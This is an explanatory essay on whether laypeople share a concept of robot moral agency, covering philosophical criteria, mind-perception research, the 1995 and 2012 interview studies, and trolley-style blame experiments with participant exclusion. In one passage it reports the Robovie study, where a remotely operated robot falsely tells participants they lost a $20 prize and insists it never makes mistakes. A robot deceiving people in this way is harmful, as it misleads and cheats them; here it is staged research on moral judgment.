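# Do people share a concept of robot moral agency, and what follows for assessing robots?

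## What it would mean for people to share a concept of robot moral agency

Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong in a way that makes praise or blame fitting. It is why we can blame an adult for stealing a wallet but not a storm for flattening a house. Philosophers disagree about whether a robot or a computer program could have this capacity, and since the 1990s researchers have also asked people with no philosophical training versions of the question. They often give participants a vignette (a short written story) in which a robot does something questionable, and ask whether the robot did wrong, how much blame it deserves, or whether it can tell right from wrong. Some proposed tests of robots use such answers as the standard.

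That works only if people understand the question in roughly the same way and answer it from a reasonably settled idea. They may, but checking takes some care, because people can disagree about a robot for several different reasons and can also appear to agree when they don't.

### Agents and patients

A being has moral patiency if it can be wronged. Moral status is the wider term that covers both agency and patiency. A five-month-old baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. It is wrong to hurt the baby, and nobody blames the baby for pulling hair. Most people would probably say the same of dogs.

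The reverse case, an agent that nobody could wrong, sounds stranger. Philosophers have traditionally taken every moral agent to be a moral patient too. But Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that if patiency requires consciousness, a machine with no inner experience might act for moral reasons and still not be a patient. So thinking it cruel to kick a robot doesn't commit someone to any view on whether the robot would be to blame if it kicked a person.

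### What philosophers require of a moral agent

On the standard conception, moral agency requires mental features such as consciousness, free will or genuine intention. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), starts from accountability and identifies two requirements for it. The first is free choice, which at a minimum means that the agent directly causes its own behavior. Someone whom another person has drugged into helpless rage, for example, has not freely chosen to rage. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as that it is wrong to harm people without cause, recognizing which facts make a rule apply, and applying the rule correctly in plain cases.

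That list does not include consciousness. Himma adds it in a further step, arguing that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame, and that accountability therefore presupposes consciousness. Most of the later argument is about that step.

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), treats freedom as essential to moral agency. She takes five conditions from the philosophy of action: internal mental states that include an "intending to act", an outward bodily event, a causal link from the states to the event, an effect in the world, and a patient whom the effect can help or harm. She grants that computers plausibly meet all but the first. To show why the intending matters, she imagines John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John picks up a gun and shoots her. Johnson attributes the difference to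 John's intending to act, which comes from his freedom, and holds that computers can never have intendings of that sort.

Himma is more open to the possibility of robot moral agency. According to Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Himma thinks that a machine sufficiently sophisticated and similar to a human being could be conscious. Two people can therefore agree that today's robots are not moral agents but disagree as soon as a machine shows convincing signs of feeling.

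On the functionalist conception, a machine can be a moral agent without consciousness, because of what it does and the role it plays. Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed three criteria in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*: interactivity (the system changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (it can also change state without one) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system meets them depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features chosen to describe it. They then define morality as a threshold on those features. For a program that sets drug doses, the threshold might be a maximum safe dose. The program counts as good if it never exceeds that dose and as evil if it ever does.

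This makes it easy for an artificial agent to qualify as a moral agent, but it requires separating moral agency from responsibility, as Floridi and Sanders do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts, they compare artificial agents to dogs. A dog can be the source of a good or bad deed, and its owner can correct or punish it, though we don't generally hold it morally responsible. An artificial agent that behaves badly can likewise be modified or deleted, but not blamed. If being a fitting target of blame is part of moral agency, then Floridi and Sanders are using the term for something weaker. Someone could accept everything they say about a particular machine and still truthfully answer "no" when asked whether it is a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe reviewed this debate among professionals and concluded that confusion over key terms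 leaves it unclear whether the opponents are addressing the same question.

Semler's own position does not fit either camp. She keeps the demanding criteria but denies that they involve consciousness, by which she means felt experience. She holds that a moral agent needs four capacities and argues that a being could have each one without feeling anything.

- Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and on most theories desires and intentions need not either.
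- Possessing moral concepts means being able to use them accurately and in sophisticated ways. A being that has never felt pain can still know that others want to avoid it, that causing it is bad, and how it changes behavior.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons means spotting the morally relevant features of a situation, counting them for or against an action, and choosing differently when they differ. Humans often do this with the help of feelings, but feelings are one route among several.
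- Moral understanding means being able to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and to carry them over to new cases.

Her argument is most open to objection on the last of these, and she says herself that it isn't definitive. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has objected that an agent need not have felt every kind of pain but must have felt some to have any idea what its victims are going through. Semler replies that people regularly understand wrongs they could never experience (nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus) and that her opponents need to explain what having some feeling adds. The reply shifts the burden of proof, but every human who understands octopus suffering has felt something, so the examples don't show that an agent could understand suffering without any feeling. Semler also concedes that her argument won't persuade anyone who bases responsibility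 on emotion. Her conclusion is about what is possible, and she still excludes young children, animals, cash machines and simple chatbots.

### The folk concept and three tests for it

A folk concept is what people without special training understand a term to mean when they use it. Studying that understanding is different from studying the thing itself. The psychologist Malle and the philosopher Knobe (2001) studied how people use the concepts of desire and intention to interpret one another, setting aside what desires and intentions really are. Likewise, "perceived moral agency" is the degree to which people see a machine as a moral agent, whether or not it is one. If Himma is right, a unanimous public could be wrong about a robot. But the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defines a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia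 of Philosophy), and on that definition the public's view partly determines whether a robot is a moral agent.

What would show that a folk concept is shared? Three tests are useful.

If people share a concept of robot moral agency, they should show *agreement* by applying it to the same cases. For example, if one participant blames a delivery robot for running over a foot, most others who read the same story should blame it too.

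*Stability*: a person's answer does not change with wording, question order or other irrelevant details.

*Internal consistency* means that a person's answers fit together. Someone who says that blame requires the ability to foresee harm, and that the robot cannot foresee harm, should not then blame the robot. Testing for it requires distinguishing norm judgments, about what an agent should or may do, from blame judgments, about how much blame an agent deserves for what it did. A person can consistently think that a robot ought to have braked and that nobody should blame it for failing to.

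Concepts can pass at least some of this. The usual model is intentionality, the idea of doing something on purpose. In 1997 Malle and Knobe reported that people judge the same behaviors intentional, with or without a definition in front of them. Chandrashekar, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, describes two replications, with 46 and 817 participants. Agreement was again high, and supplying a definition again made no detectable difference, which is what one would expect if people already had the concept. (Stability was not perfect: people gave higher ratings on average when they took the actor's perspective than when they took an observer's.)

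The standard for sharing a concept shouldn't be much higher than that, because people differ even in their concepts of common animals. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, and asked each question twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. From these patterns they estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants in the population. They also found that people overestimate how many others share their concepts. So a person's consistent answers are no evidence that others would answer the same way, and neither is a participant's confidence that "everyone knows what blame means". People can still talk about finches despite this variation. For robots, the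 variation matters if it affects the judgments that somebody wants to rely on.

It is hard to decide which changes should count as irrelevant in the stability test. Scientific American described research in which people more readily ascribed conscious feeling to a creature with a human-looking body, even after the researchers had controlled for whether it had a computer processor or a brain inside. On the standard conception, this looks like a bias, because looking human is different from having feelings. But Coeckelbergh (2009) has argued that how a being appears and performs matters morally, rather than its inner intentional states, and anyone who accepts this view can justifiably let the body influence their judgment. Changes in question order or trivial phrasing make a cleaner test, because they are irrelevant on every theory of moral agency.

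### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about the concept

Suppose the delivery robot has run over the foot and three people are discussing it. Ana thinks the robot could foresee the harm, and that foresight is enough for blame. Ben agrees that foresight would be enough but thinks the robot had none. Carla thinks the robot did foresee the harm, but she won't blame anything that cannot feel.

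Ana and Ben share a concept of moral agency but disagree about a fact, which an engineer could settle by checking the robot's logs. Ana and Carla agree about the robot but disagree about the concept, so the logs can't settle their dispute. If a questionnaire's only question were "Is the robot to blame?", Ben and Carla would give the same answer, even though they disagree about both the robot and the concept.

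Researchers can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking participants what they think the robot can do, or by fixing its abilities in the vignette. Neither method is fully reliable, since a participant may read that a robot "understood" the danger and not believe it. Philosophers use a cleaner case, the zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing, so its abilities are settled in advance. Semler is inclined to hold the zombie responsible for the harm it does, while Véliz denies that it is a moral agent, so their remaining disagreement is conceptual.

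### Why an average is not enough

Studies of blame often report an average, which doesn't show how much people agree. For example, two groups of 100 people might rate how much blame a robot deserves, from 0 to 100. If everyone in the first group answers 50, while in the second fifty people answer 0 and fifty answer 100, both groups have an average of 50.

| | Everyone answers 50 | Half answer 0, half answer 100 |
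|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 50 |
| Chance that two random members agree | 100% | about 50% |
| Members who hold the average view | 100 | 0 |

Because the averages are identical, a reader who sees only the averages can't tell a shared moderate view from two opposed ones. Recruiting more people doesn't help. With 10,000 participants split in the same way, the average would be estimated precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49 to 51, but no participant would hold that average view.

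Changes in an average are just as ambiguous, because they can come from a small shift in everyone's answers or a large shift in a few people's. If rewording a vignette raises the average from 50 to 60, everyone in the uniform group may have moved up ten points. In the split group, ten of the people who had answered 0 may have switched to 100 while the other ninety kept their answers.

We need the whole distribution of answers, and preferably the reasons for them, to tell these cases apart. Even if everyone in a group answers 50, they may not agree, because a 50 can mean "half to blame" or "no idea".

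### Mind perception and the robot Kismet

Blame seems to depend on what sort of mind people think a being has. Psychologists call the attribution of mental capacities to a being mind perception, and much of the work on it goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In that study, people went online and compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. They compared the characters in pairs on one capacity at a time, such as feeling pain or planning. The 2,040 participants completed 2,399 surveys of 78 comparisons each.

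The ratings fell into two clusters. *Experience* included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and other feelings, and accounted for 88% of the variance. *Agency* included self-control, memory, planning, thought and "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing", and accounted for 8%. (Agency here means a set of mental capacities, and having it is not the same as being a moral agent.) The more agency a character had, the more people thought it deserved punishment for causing a death, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that people connect agency with moral agency and experience with moral patiency.

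Respondents had read that the robot Kismet perceives social signals and responds with its gaze, face, posture and "vocal babbles". According to the commentary *How Conscious Is Your Robot?*, Kismet scored close to zero on experience on the published chart, lower than the dead woman, with only God in the same range.

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) averaged each character's ratings across respondents and then looked for clusters in those averages, as they explain in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Their finding therefore describes thirteen average characters, and individual respondents may have disagreed a good deal. It doesn't establish that people carry a mental map on which robots have a fixed place. It also can't show whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another, because most respondents filled in a single survey. The person who judged whether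 Kismet could tell right from wrong was usually not the person who judged whether it deserved punishment. The comparisons were also relative. Someone who thought that a frog and a robot both deserved punishment would have marked "both equally", and so would someone who thought the idea absurd for either.

In the supplementary results, Republicans rated the robot lower in agency than Democrats did. This is weak evidence of division, because the researchers ran 234 such comparisons and found 23 significant differences, when a 5% threshold would produce about twelve by chance.

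### Where an assessment relies on a shared concept

An assessment that uses human judges can depend on the assumption that people share a concept of robot moral agency. In a Moral Turing Test, for instance, people compare a machine's moral answers or conduct with a human's. If the judges are divided like the group that answers 0 and 100, the robot's result will depend on who is on the panel.

An assessment of robots can also depend on a shared concept of moral agency through its questions. Scores on an item such as "this robot has a sense of right and wrong" are comparable only if respondents take it to mean roughly the same thing. If one person thinks it is about feeling guilt and another thinks it is about following safety rules, a score that combines their answers measures neither.

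Measured agreement also depends on which participants researchers exclude, and this dependence is the least visible. Some participants refuse to treat a robot as a proper target of moral judgment because they see it as only a machine. This refusal is called disqualification, and researchers may leave these participants out of the analysis. Suppose 30 of 100 participants refuse and the other 70 all blame the robot. If the 30 are left out, the study shows complete agreement, even though they rejected the question.

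## Interviews about a faulty computer (1995) and an unfair robot (2012)

In an interview, someone who thinks it makes no sense to blame a machine can say so, and the interviewer can ask why. Few questionnaires allow that, so two small interview studies are still worth reading closely, even though the machines in them are old. In 1995, students discussed a story in which a computer error had harmed someone. In 2012, a robot told students in person that they had lost a game they had won, which cost them $20.

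### The faulty computer

People often "blame the computer", and Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, wanted to know whether they mean it or are only using moral language figuratively. The researchers interviewed 29 male computer science majors at a Californian research university for an hour and a half each. They had wanted half the sample to be women, but too few women were studying the subject there. The students knew how programs work, so ignorance of the basics can't explain their answers.

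The interviewers asked whether computers can make decisions and whether they can have intentions. They also told two stories. In one, a computer system that administers radiation treatment makes an error and gives a cancer patient too much. In the other, a system that rates job seekers makes an error and rejects a qualified worker. Each story had three versions, which differed in how much a human was involved:

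- The system ran with no human intervention.
- A person with little authority or expertise operated it (in the radiation story, a hospital orderly).
- A person with both authority and expertise oversaw it (the attending physician).

For each version the students said whether they blamed the computer, its designer, its operator or the organization's administrators.

Of the students, 79% said that computers make decisions, 45% said that they have intentions, and 83% said at least one of the two. Twelve students (41%) said both, eleven said only that computers make decisions, one said only that they have intentions, and five said neither.

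Far fewer blamed the computer, on average 21% (six students). This figure did not change significantly between the stories or with the human's role, but with so few students blaming the computer, Friedman and Millett could have detected only a large change. In any given version, at least eighteen students credited computers with decisions or intentions but didn't blame the one in the story. So whatever these students meant by "decision" and "intention", they did not treat having them as enough for blame.

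### Agreement about programming, disagreement about deciding

When the interviewers asked why computers do or don't make decisions, 95% said that computers are deterministic, follow rules or algorithms, or lack free will. One student who thought computers make decisions said that the computer follows a strict algorithm, so "it's a decision but not an open-ended one." Another, who thought they don't, called the computer's outputs "decisions that somebody else has made before and programmed into the computer".

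Both students could have written the same program and predicted the same output, but they disagreed about whether following a program counts as deciding. Inspecting the machine wouldn't settle that, just as reading the delivery robot's logs couldn't settle the dispute between Ana and Carla. Philosophers have long had a similar disagreement about whether a person's choice can be free if earlier causes determined it.

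The students' disagreement about whether computers make decisions may be partly about the word "decide". All 23 students who said that computers make decisions also said that computers decide differently from humans. So a student who said "yes, but not like ours" and one who said "no, the programmer decided" may have understood computers in much the same way. We could check by asking both to describe what the computer does without using the word "decide". If their descriptions matched, they would disagree only about the word. The choice of word can still matter, because a student who traces every decision back to the programmer has an obvious person to blame.

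The students gave more varied reasons when asked about intentions. Among those who denied that computers have them, 36% appealed to determinism, 14% to a lack of emotions, 7% to a lack of consciousness and 7% to the lack of a soul, while the other 36% didn't elaborate. The sample was so small that 7% is one student. Although these students all gave the same answer, a computer with convincing emotions might persuade some of them but not the one who cited the soul.

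The thirteen students who said that computers do have intentions gave only vague reasons, often just repeating the claim, even though the interviewers had probed them as much as the others. Ten of them added that computer intentions differ from human ones. A person who can't justify a judgment may still have a concept behind it. Many people, for example, would struggle to say why they think a dog has intentions. But we'd also expect an unexplained "yes" from someone who has picked up a habit of speech, such as saying that the printer "wants" more paper.

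### Whether "blame" meant the same thing

Friedman and Millett also classified the students' reasons for blaming or not blaming, averaging across the stories and versions.

| | The computer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for blaming | 96% cited its part in the events that led to the harm | 80% cited a failure to perform as well as one could reasonably expect, such as negligence |
| Reasons for not blaming | 97% cited qualities that diminish its agency | 55% cited adequate performance, 41% deference to an authority |

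These percentages are less reliable than the yes-or-no results. An independent scorer who recoded 28% of the data agreed with the original coding on 96% of the students' judgments but on only 74% of their justifications. Still, the differences in the table are too large for coding errors to explain easily.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal responsibility, which requires only that something caused the outcome, from liability, which typically also requires fault. The students mostly cited fault when they blamed people, but nearly always cited causation when they blamed the computer. We use "blame" in the causal sense when we blame a frayed cable for a fire, without implying that the cable was at fault.

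If the six students meant only that a computer error caused the harm, they were repeating what the interviewers had told everyone, and the other 23 would have agreed. The students would then have disagreed little about blame, and Friedman and Millett would be claiming too much when they describe the six as holding computers "morally responsible".

However, the six may have understood the question as a moral one and held that causing harm is enough for blame when the thing that causes it makes decisions. The interviewers used the same word when asking about the computer, the designer and the operator, and most students took the question about the computer as a moral one. They answered that a computer isn't the sort of thing one can blame, which would be an odd reply to a question about causes.

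The 96% comes from at most six students, while the 80% comes from the whole sample. It would help most to know how those six justified blaming people, but the paper doesn't report this. If they also cited causation when they blamed people, they had one undemanding idea of blame. If they cited negligence instead, they were using the word in two ways. The second seems more likely, because a computer error is by nature a failure to perform as expected. The students who blamed the computer could easily have held it to the standard that students applied to people, but they hardly ever did.

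### The unfair robot

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) made the participant the victim, rather than somebody else as in the 1995 stories. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. It appeared to act by itself, but a researcher in another room controlled what it said and where it went.

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues published the script in *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013). Robovie shakes the participant's hand, talks about bonsai trees and compliments the participant's shoes. It also contradicts the experimenter about where the trees came from, and the experimenter concedes that Robovie is right. The participant then does a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for spotting at least seven items from a list of twenty in two minutes. The researchers had made the hunt easy enough for everyone to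 succeed, but Robovie announces that the participant found only five items.

According to the University of Washington, most participants argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Its script included replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." In an exchange that Time transcribed, Robovie says it is responsible for the judgment, and shortly afterwards the participant tells it, "You're lying."

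Each participant then had a 50-minute interview about Robovie and two comparison cases, a human who did the same thing and a vending machine that failed to give change. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) held Robovie accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than the human and more accountable than the vending machine.

They were at least as divided about its mind. Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, reports that about three-quarters thought Robovie could think, half thought it was conscious and about 30% thought it had emotions. They split evenly over whether it was simply a technology or something between a technology and a living being. On social questions, Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that 78% would forgive Robovie if it upset them, 70% thought it could be their friend and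 5% thought it could be an intimate friend.

These results are poor by the agreement test. If we pick two of the forty participants at random, the chance that they agree on whether Robovie was accountable at all is about 53%. A twenty-to-twenty split would give the lowest possible chance, 49%, and the question about consciousness gives the same figure.

Kahn and colleagues discuss the idea that social robots belong to a new category of being, between the living and the merely technological. If everyone shared this concept of Robovie, we would expect them to hold it moderately accountable. But only about half of the participants placed it in between, and fourteen gave it no accountability at all.

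If 26 participants held Robovie accountable and only about twelve thought it had emotions, then at least fourteen or so held it accountable without thinking it had emotions. Similarly, at least six held it accountable without calling it conscious. Himma, who thinks that accountability presupposes consciousness, would say those participants were wrong, but they were inconsistent only if they shared Himma's view.

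### What participants said about its feelings, free will and blame

The coding manual quotes many of the participants at length. The quotations illustrate categories for coders, so we can't infer from them how common each line of thought was, but they show how differently people understood the same questions.

One participant was sure that Robovie had free will, saying "I mean he chose to fail me" and adding that nobody had told it to. Another said no, because Robovie couldn't just get on the elevator and leave the building. A third also said no, because they had never seen it play or learn by itself. These participants were answering three different questions, about whether Robovie could choose, whether it was free to leave and whether it could learn on its own.

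The participant who thought that nobody had told Robovie what to do was also mistaken. The researchers had written the verdict in advance, and a hidden operator delivered it. At the end of the interview, participants were asked whether someone might have been controlling the robot, and were then told that someone was. A participant who already suspected this might have excused Robovie because they blamed the operator, which would be a disagreement about the facts.

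People's beliefs about who controls Robovie affect how they see it. In one of the experiments in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014), 80 adults watched a video of Robovie working with a person on a shared task. Half read that Robovie generated its own behavior, and half read that somebody controlled it remotely. The first group attributed more agency to Robovie, and that difference accounted for the extra credit they gave it. The experiment tested credit for good work, and people may assign blame differently. Still, the result suggests that people broadly share the idea that an agent must be the source of what it does.

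The 1995 split over programming reappeared in participants' comments on Robovie's feelings. One said that "he can be programmed to act upset, but he's not like really upset." Another thought that Robovie definitely enjoyed bonsai trees, even if somebody had written the enjoyment into its code, and compared this to preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate without knowing why. Both accepted that programming might explain the behavior, but only the first took this to mean that the feeling was fake. Later questionnaires such as the Perceived Moral Agency scale ask whether a robot only does what its programming dictates, but people who agree on that can still disagree about what it implies.

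The reasons for and against holding Robovie accountable varied just as much. One participant rated its accountability six or seven out of seven because "the mistake falls to him", which sounds like causal responsibility. Another remark, "He's accountable because that's his job", is closer to what philosophers call role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. Among the reasons against, one participant likened Robovie to a baby that breaks something without knowing what it is doing, and another wondered whether they had spoken loudly enough for the robot to hear.

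Kahn and colleagues tried to separate some of these senses by asking for two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how responsible Robovie was and one for how accountable. It isn't clear that this worked. One participant said that a vending machine that kept the change wouldn't be responsible, because it can't help malfunctioning, but would be accountable, because giving change is its purpose. Another said that a vending machine can't be accountable, because it can't make judgments. The interviewers had an example to explain the difference, but the coders had to record whether each participant heard it near the beginning, at the end or not at all. The university's summary of the results uses a third term, describing the 65% as the share who said that Robovie was "to blame".

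### What interviews reveal and what they add

A rating scale would have hidden most of this. For example, one participant was inclined to forgive Robovie because they doubted how accountable a robot could be, and another compared it to forgiving a muddy dog because "he's just a dog". A willingness to forgive seems to imply that there is something to forgive, but these two came close to saying that the robot couldn't be blamed. Some participants in later moral dilemma experiments said so openly.

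Interviews also show people changing their minds. One participant first said that the vending machine may be responsible, then stopped ("But then again wait") and decided that it wasn't, because it was a machine. In an interview quoted by Live Science, a student was about to call Robovie "someone" but corrected it to "something". A questionnaire would have recorded only their final answers. Some of these people seem to have been forming a view as they spoke, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were consulting a settled concept.

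But an interviewer can also suggest a view to a participant. One participant rated the human in the comparison case at five or six, and said that humans make mistakes and the person might not have heard properly. The interviewer then asked whether humans were more responsible because they had more capacity, and the participant said "Um-hm". Capacity is a respectable philosophical reason, but the interviewer raised it before the participant did. The interviewers also sometimes called Robovie "he" in their follow-up questions.

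Coding also removed some detail, because coders were instructed to record only the affirmation when a participant's reasons both affirmed and denied something of the same kind. In the coding manual's example, "he can talk, but he can't communicate" is coded as "he can talk". The rule applied only to reasons, so it didn't affect the 65%, but any tally of the reasons would make Robovie look more capable than the participants thought it was.

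The experiment encouraged people to hold the robot accountable. An experimenter introduced Robovie as if it were a colleague, deferred to its memory and left it in charge of the prize. Robovie then told many of those who objected that it was the one responsible, and soon afterwards an interviewer asked them how responsible it was. Some may have been repeating what Robovie had told them. A version in which Robovie blamed its programmers would have shown how much its claim affected their answers.

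Both samples were small and consisted of students. Even if they had been random, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 10% to 38% for the share who blamed the computer in 1995 and roughly 50% to 78% for the share who held Robovie accountable in 2012. The studies don't show that people had become more willing to blame machines, even though these intervals don't overlap, because the situations were too different. Robovie had a body and a voice and had just cost the participants money, whereas the computer had harmed a stranger in a story. The 65% also includes anyone who gave Robovie any accountability at all.

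The machines have changed too. In 1995, a student could say that a programmer had already told the computer how to proceed in each case. In 2012, Robovie needed a hidden person to converse as well as it did. Current language models hold such conversations unaided, and they learn from data, so no programmer has decided in advance what they will say. The argument that a computer makes no decisions because a programmer has already made them therefore doesn't fit these models, though a student could still argue that they have no intentions because they lack a soul.

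## Moral dilemma experiments and the participants who reject the question

Online experiments give people less room to object than the interviews did. Everyone, including those who find the question absurd, reads a short story and sets a slider that runs from no blame to the most blame possible. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their collaborators have run many such experiments, mostly about robots that have to decide who dies. They also ask participants to explain each answer in writing so they can see who rejected the question, and they often leave those people out of the analysis.

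### A runaway train in a coal mine

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people morally judge a human and a robot that make the same decision. It consisted of two online experiments with 316 participants in total.

Their story is a version of the trolley problem. In a coal mine, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting a railway switch when a train with four miners on board loses its brakes. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the agent switches it onto a side rail, the four will live but the train will kill one miner working there. Some participants read that the agent switched the train, and others read that it didn't.

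Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, later summarized the results:

| | Agent switched the train (one died) | Agent did nothing (four died) |
|---|---|---|
| Called the human's decision wrong | 49% | 15% |
| Called the robot's decision wrong | 13% | 30% |
| Average blame for the human (0–100) | 60 | 12 |
| Average blame for the robot (0–100) | 40 | 29 |

Compared with the human, the robot got 20 points less blame for killing the one miner and 17 points more for letting the four die. The team calls this the human–robot asymmetry. The result is relative to the human, as the robot still got more blame for switching the train than for doing nothing. The next year, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz described the 2015 finding as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action, a stronger claim than these averages support.

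### How researchers identify people who reject the question

The procedure is easiest to follow in a study from 2017. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, borrowed the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a missile strike would stop a suicide bombing but might kill a child. In their version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike. They asked 720 people whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the agent deserved. After each answer, the participant typed a reason, and the researchers sorted the reasons in three steps:

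1. A program searched for phrases such as "it's a machine", "it's not a person", "merely programmed" and "doesn't have a moral compass".
2. Human judges read some of the responses, added refusals that the program had missed and removed any that it had flagged by mistake.
3. The researchers dropped everyone still on the list and analyzed the rest.

Two human coders agreed on 93% of the responses, so disqualification (the refusal to judge a robot morally) seems fairly easy to recognize.

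The method identifies only people who write their objection down. Someone who gives the drone zero blame because it is a machine, but explains that the strike prevented a bombing, stays in the sample. The method also puts different objections in one category. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, list the usual objections that a robot has no moral compass, that it lacks moral emotions or conscious thought, or that it only follows programs, so the blame belongs to the humans who wrote them. People with different views can give the same verdict, as Ben and Carla do about the delivery robot.

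### How many people reject it

In the missile study, 29% of the people who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone rejected the question. If the groups were the same size, about 190 of the 480 people rejected it. The team republished the work as a book chapter in 2019. According to the chapter, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI and 51% about the drone. That puts the refusals at 28% and 49%, nearly the same as in the earlier version, but the chapter's 51% counts the people who accepted the question about the drone rather than those who rejected it.

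Many more people rejected the drone than the AI as a target of blame, which is odd because both faced the same decision. People may think of drones as remote-controlled aircraft with a human pilot who can be blamed. But people don't always accept AIs as targets of blame more readily than machines with bodies. In one of the 2016 train experiments, among participants who saw a picture of the agent, 45% rejected a stationary AI, compared with 26% for the two robots.

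Komatsu and colleagues calculated that, on average, 32.0% of participants rejected the question in three American studies of the train dilemma. They expected a lower rate in Japan, where people supposedly see robots as helpers similar to humans. When they translated the story into Japanese, 39 of the 240 people who read about the robot (16.3%) rejected the question.

Because that comparison was between studies done years apart, they ran a second experiment in both countries at once. In this one, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute that would drop a cart and a miner onto the tracks. The refusal rate was 18.7% in Japan and 25.1% in the United States. The gap had shrunk from almost 16 points to about 6, and it is hard to say how much of it was cultural. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age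 of 37. The coding of the Japanese answers was also less reliable.

Which question people were answering mattered more than which country they lived in. Komatsu and colleagues counted refusals separately for a norm judgment (whether it was morally permissible for the robot to intervene) and for a blame judgment:

| | Refusals in explaining norm judgments | Refusals in explaining blame judgments |
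|---|---|---|
| Japan, first experiment | 7.1% | 15.4% |
| Japan, second experiment | 4.6% | 16.7% |
| United States, second experiment | 4.6% | 23.8% |

(The blame rates for the second experiment imply about eleven more refusals than the total of 128 that they report, so these are approximate.)

Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this. A norm is a kind of rule, and a robot can follow rules. Blame requires more, such as that the robot could weigh conflicting reasons and could have acted differently. If participants reasoned this way, they applied the distinction between norms and blame consistently, which is some evidence that they share an understanding of what blame requires.

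The low refusal rate for questions about norms doesn't show that 95% of people see robots as moral agents. We can say that an elevator should stop at every floor, or that a power saw shouldn't run when its guard is off, without thinking of either as an agent. Some participants may likewise have read "permissible for the robot" as a question about how someone ought to build it.

Based on the refusal rates, two randomly chosen Americans from the second experiment would have about a 91% chance of agreeing on whether the norm question made sense for a robot, but only a 64% chance of agreeing about the blame question. For the drone in the missile study, the chance of agreement was 50%, the lowest possible.

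### What exclusion does to an average

Suppose 100 people judge a drone. Fifty of them think the question is absurd and give the drone 0, and the other fifty give it 40 on average. The average for all 100 is 20, but a researcher who drops the first fifty will report 40.

If a share *d* of the participants give zero blame and the researcher drops them, the reported average is the full average divided by 1 − *d*, so dropping half the sample doubles it. The effect is a little smaller if the people who reject the question give some blame. If they gave 5 points each in this example, the average would rise from 22.5 to 40.

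The table shows what a reported average of 40 would mean at the refusal rates above, if everyone who refused gave zero.

| | Share who refused | Average for the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, missile study | 51% | 20 |
| Robot, earlier American train studies | 32% | 27 |
| AI, missile study | 29% | 28 |
| Robot, United States, Komatsu and colleagues | 25.1% | 30 |
| Robot, Japan, Komatsu and colleagues (second experiment) | 18.7% | 33 |

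### Which conclusions survive the exclusion

Malle and colleagues defend excluding participants who rejected the question in the missile study. They point out that most of the people they dropped had given the machine little or no blame. Keeping them would therefore lower the average blame for machines, but in their view it would not affect whether people evaluate launching and canceling differently for humans and machines.

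Treating these participants separately also makes sense because a zero can mean either that the drone made the right choice or that drones can't make right or wrong choices at all. An average that mixes the two is hard to interpret, and the researchers want to know how people will judge robots once they accept them as moral agents.

In their second experiment, Komatsu and colleagues dropped 151 of the 703 people who had read about the robot. We can test the defense on this experiment by putting those 151 back, assuming they all gave zero, and splitting them evenly between the two decisions.

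| Average blame | Human | Robot, without the 151 | Robot, with the 151 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent intervened | 41.2 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
| Agent did nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 | 18.6 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 33.2 | 26.1 |

The asymmetry remains, because the robot's blame relative to the human's is still higher for doing nothing than for intervening. But Komatsu and colleagues also report that people blamed the robot and the human equally for intervening and blamed the robot slightly more overall. With everyone included, the robot would get about eight points less blame than the human for intervening, and slightly less overall. The defense therefore supports the claim of an asymmetry but not the claims about the amount of blame.

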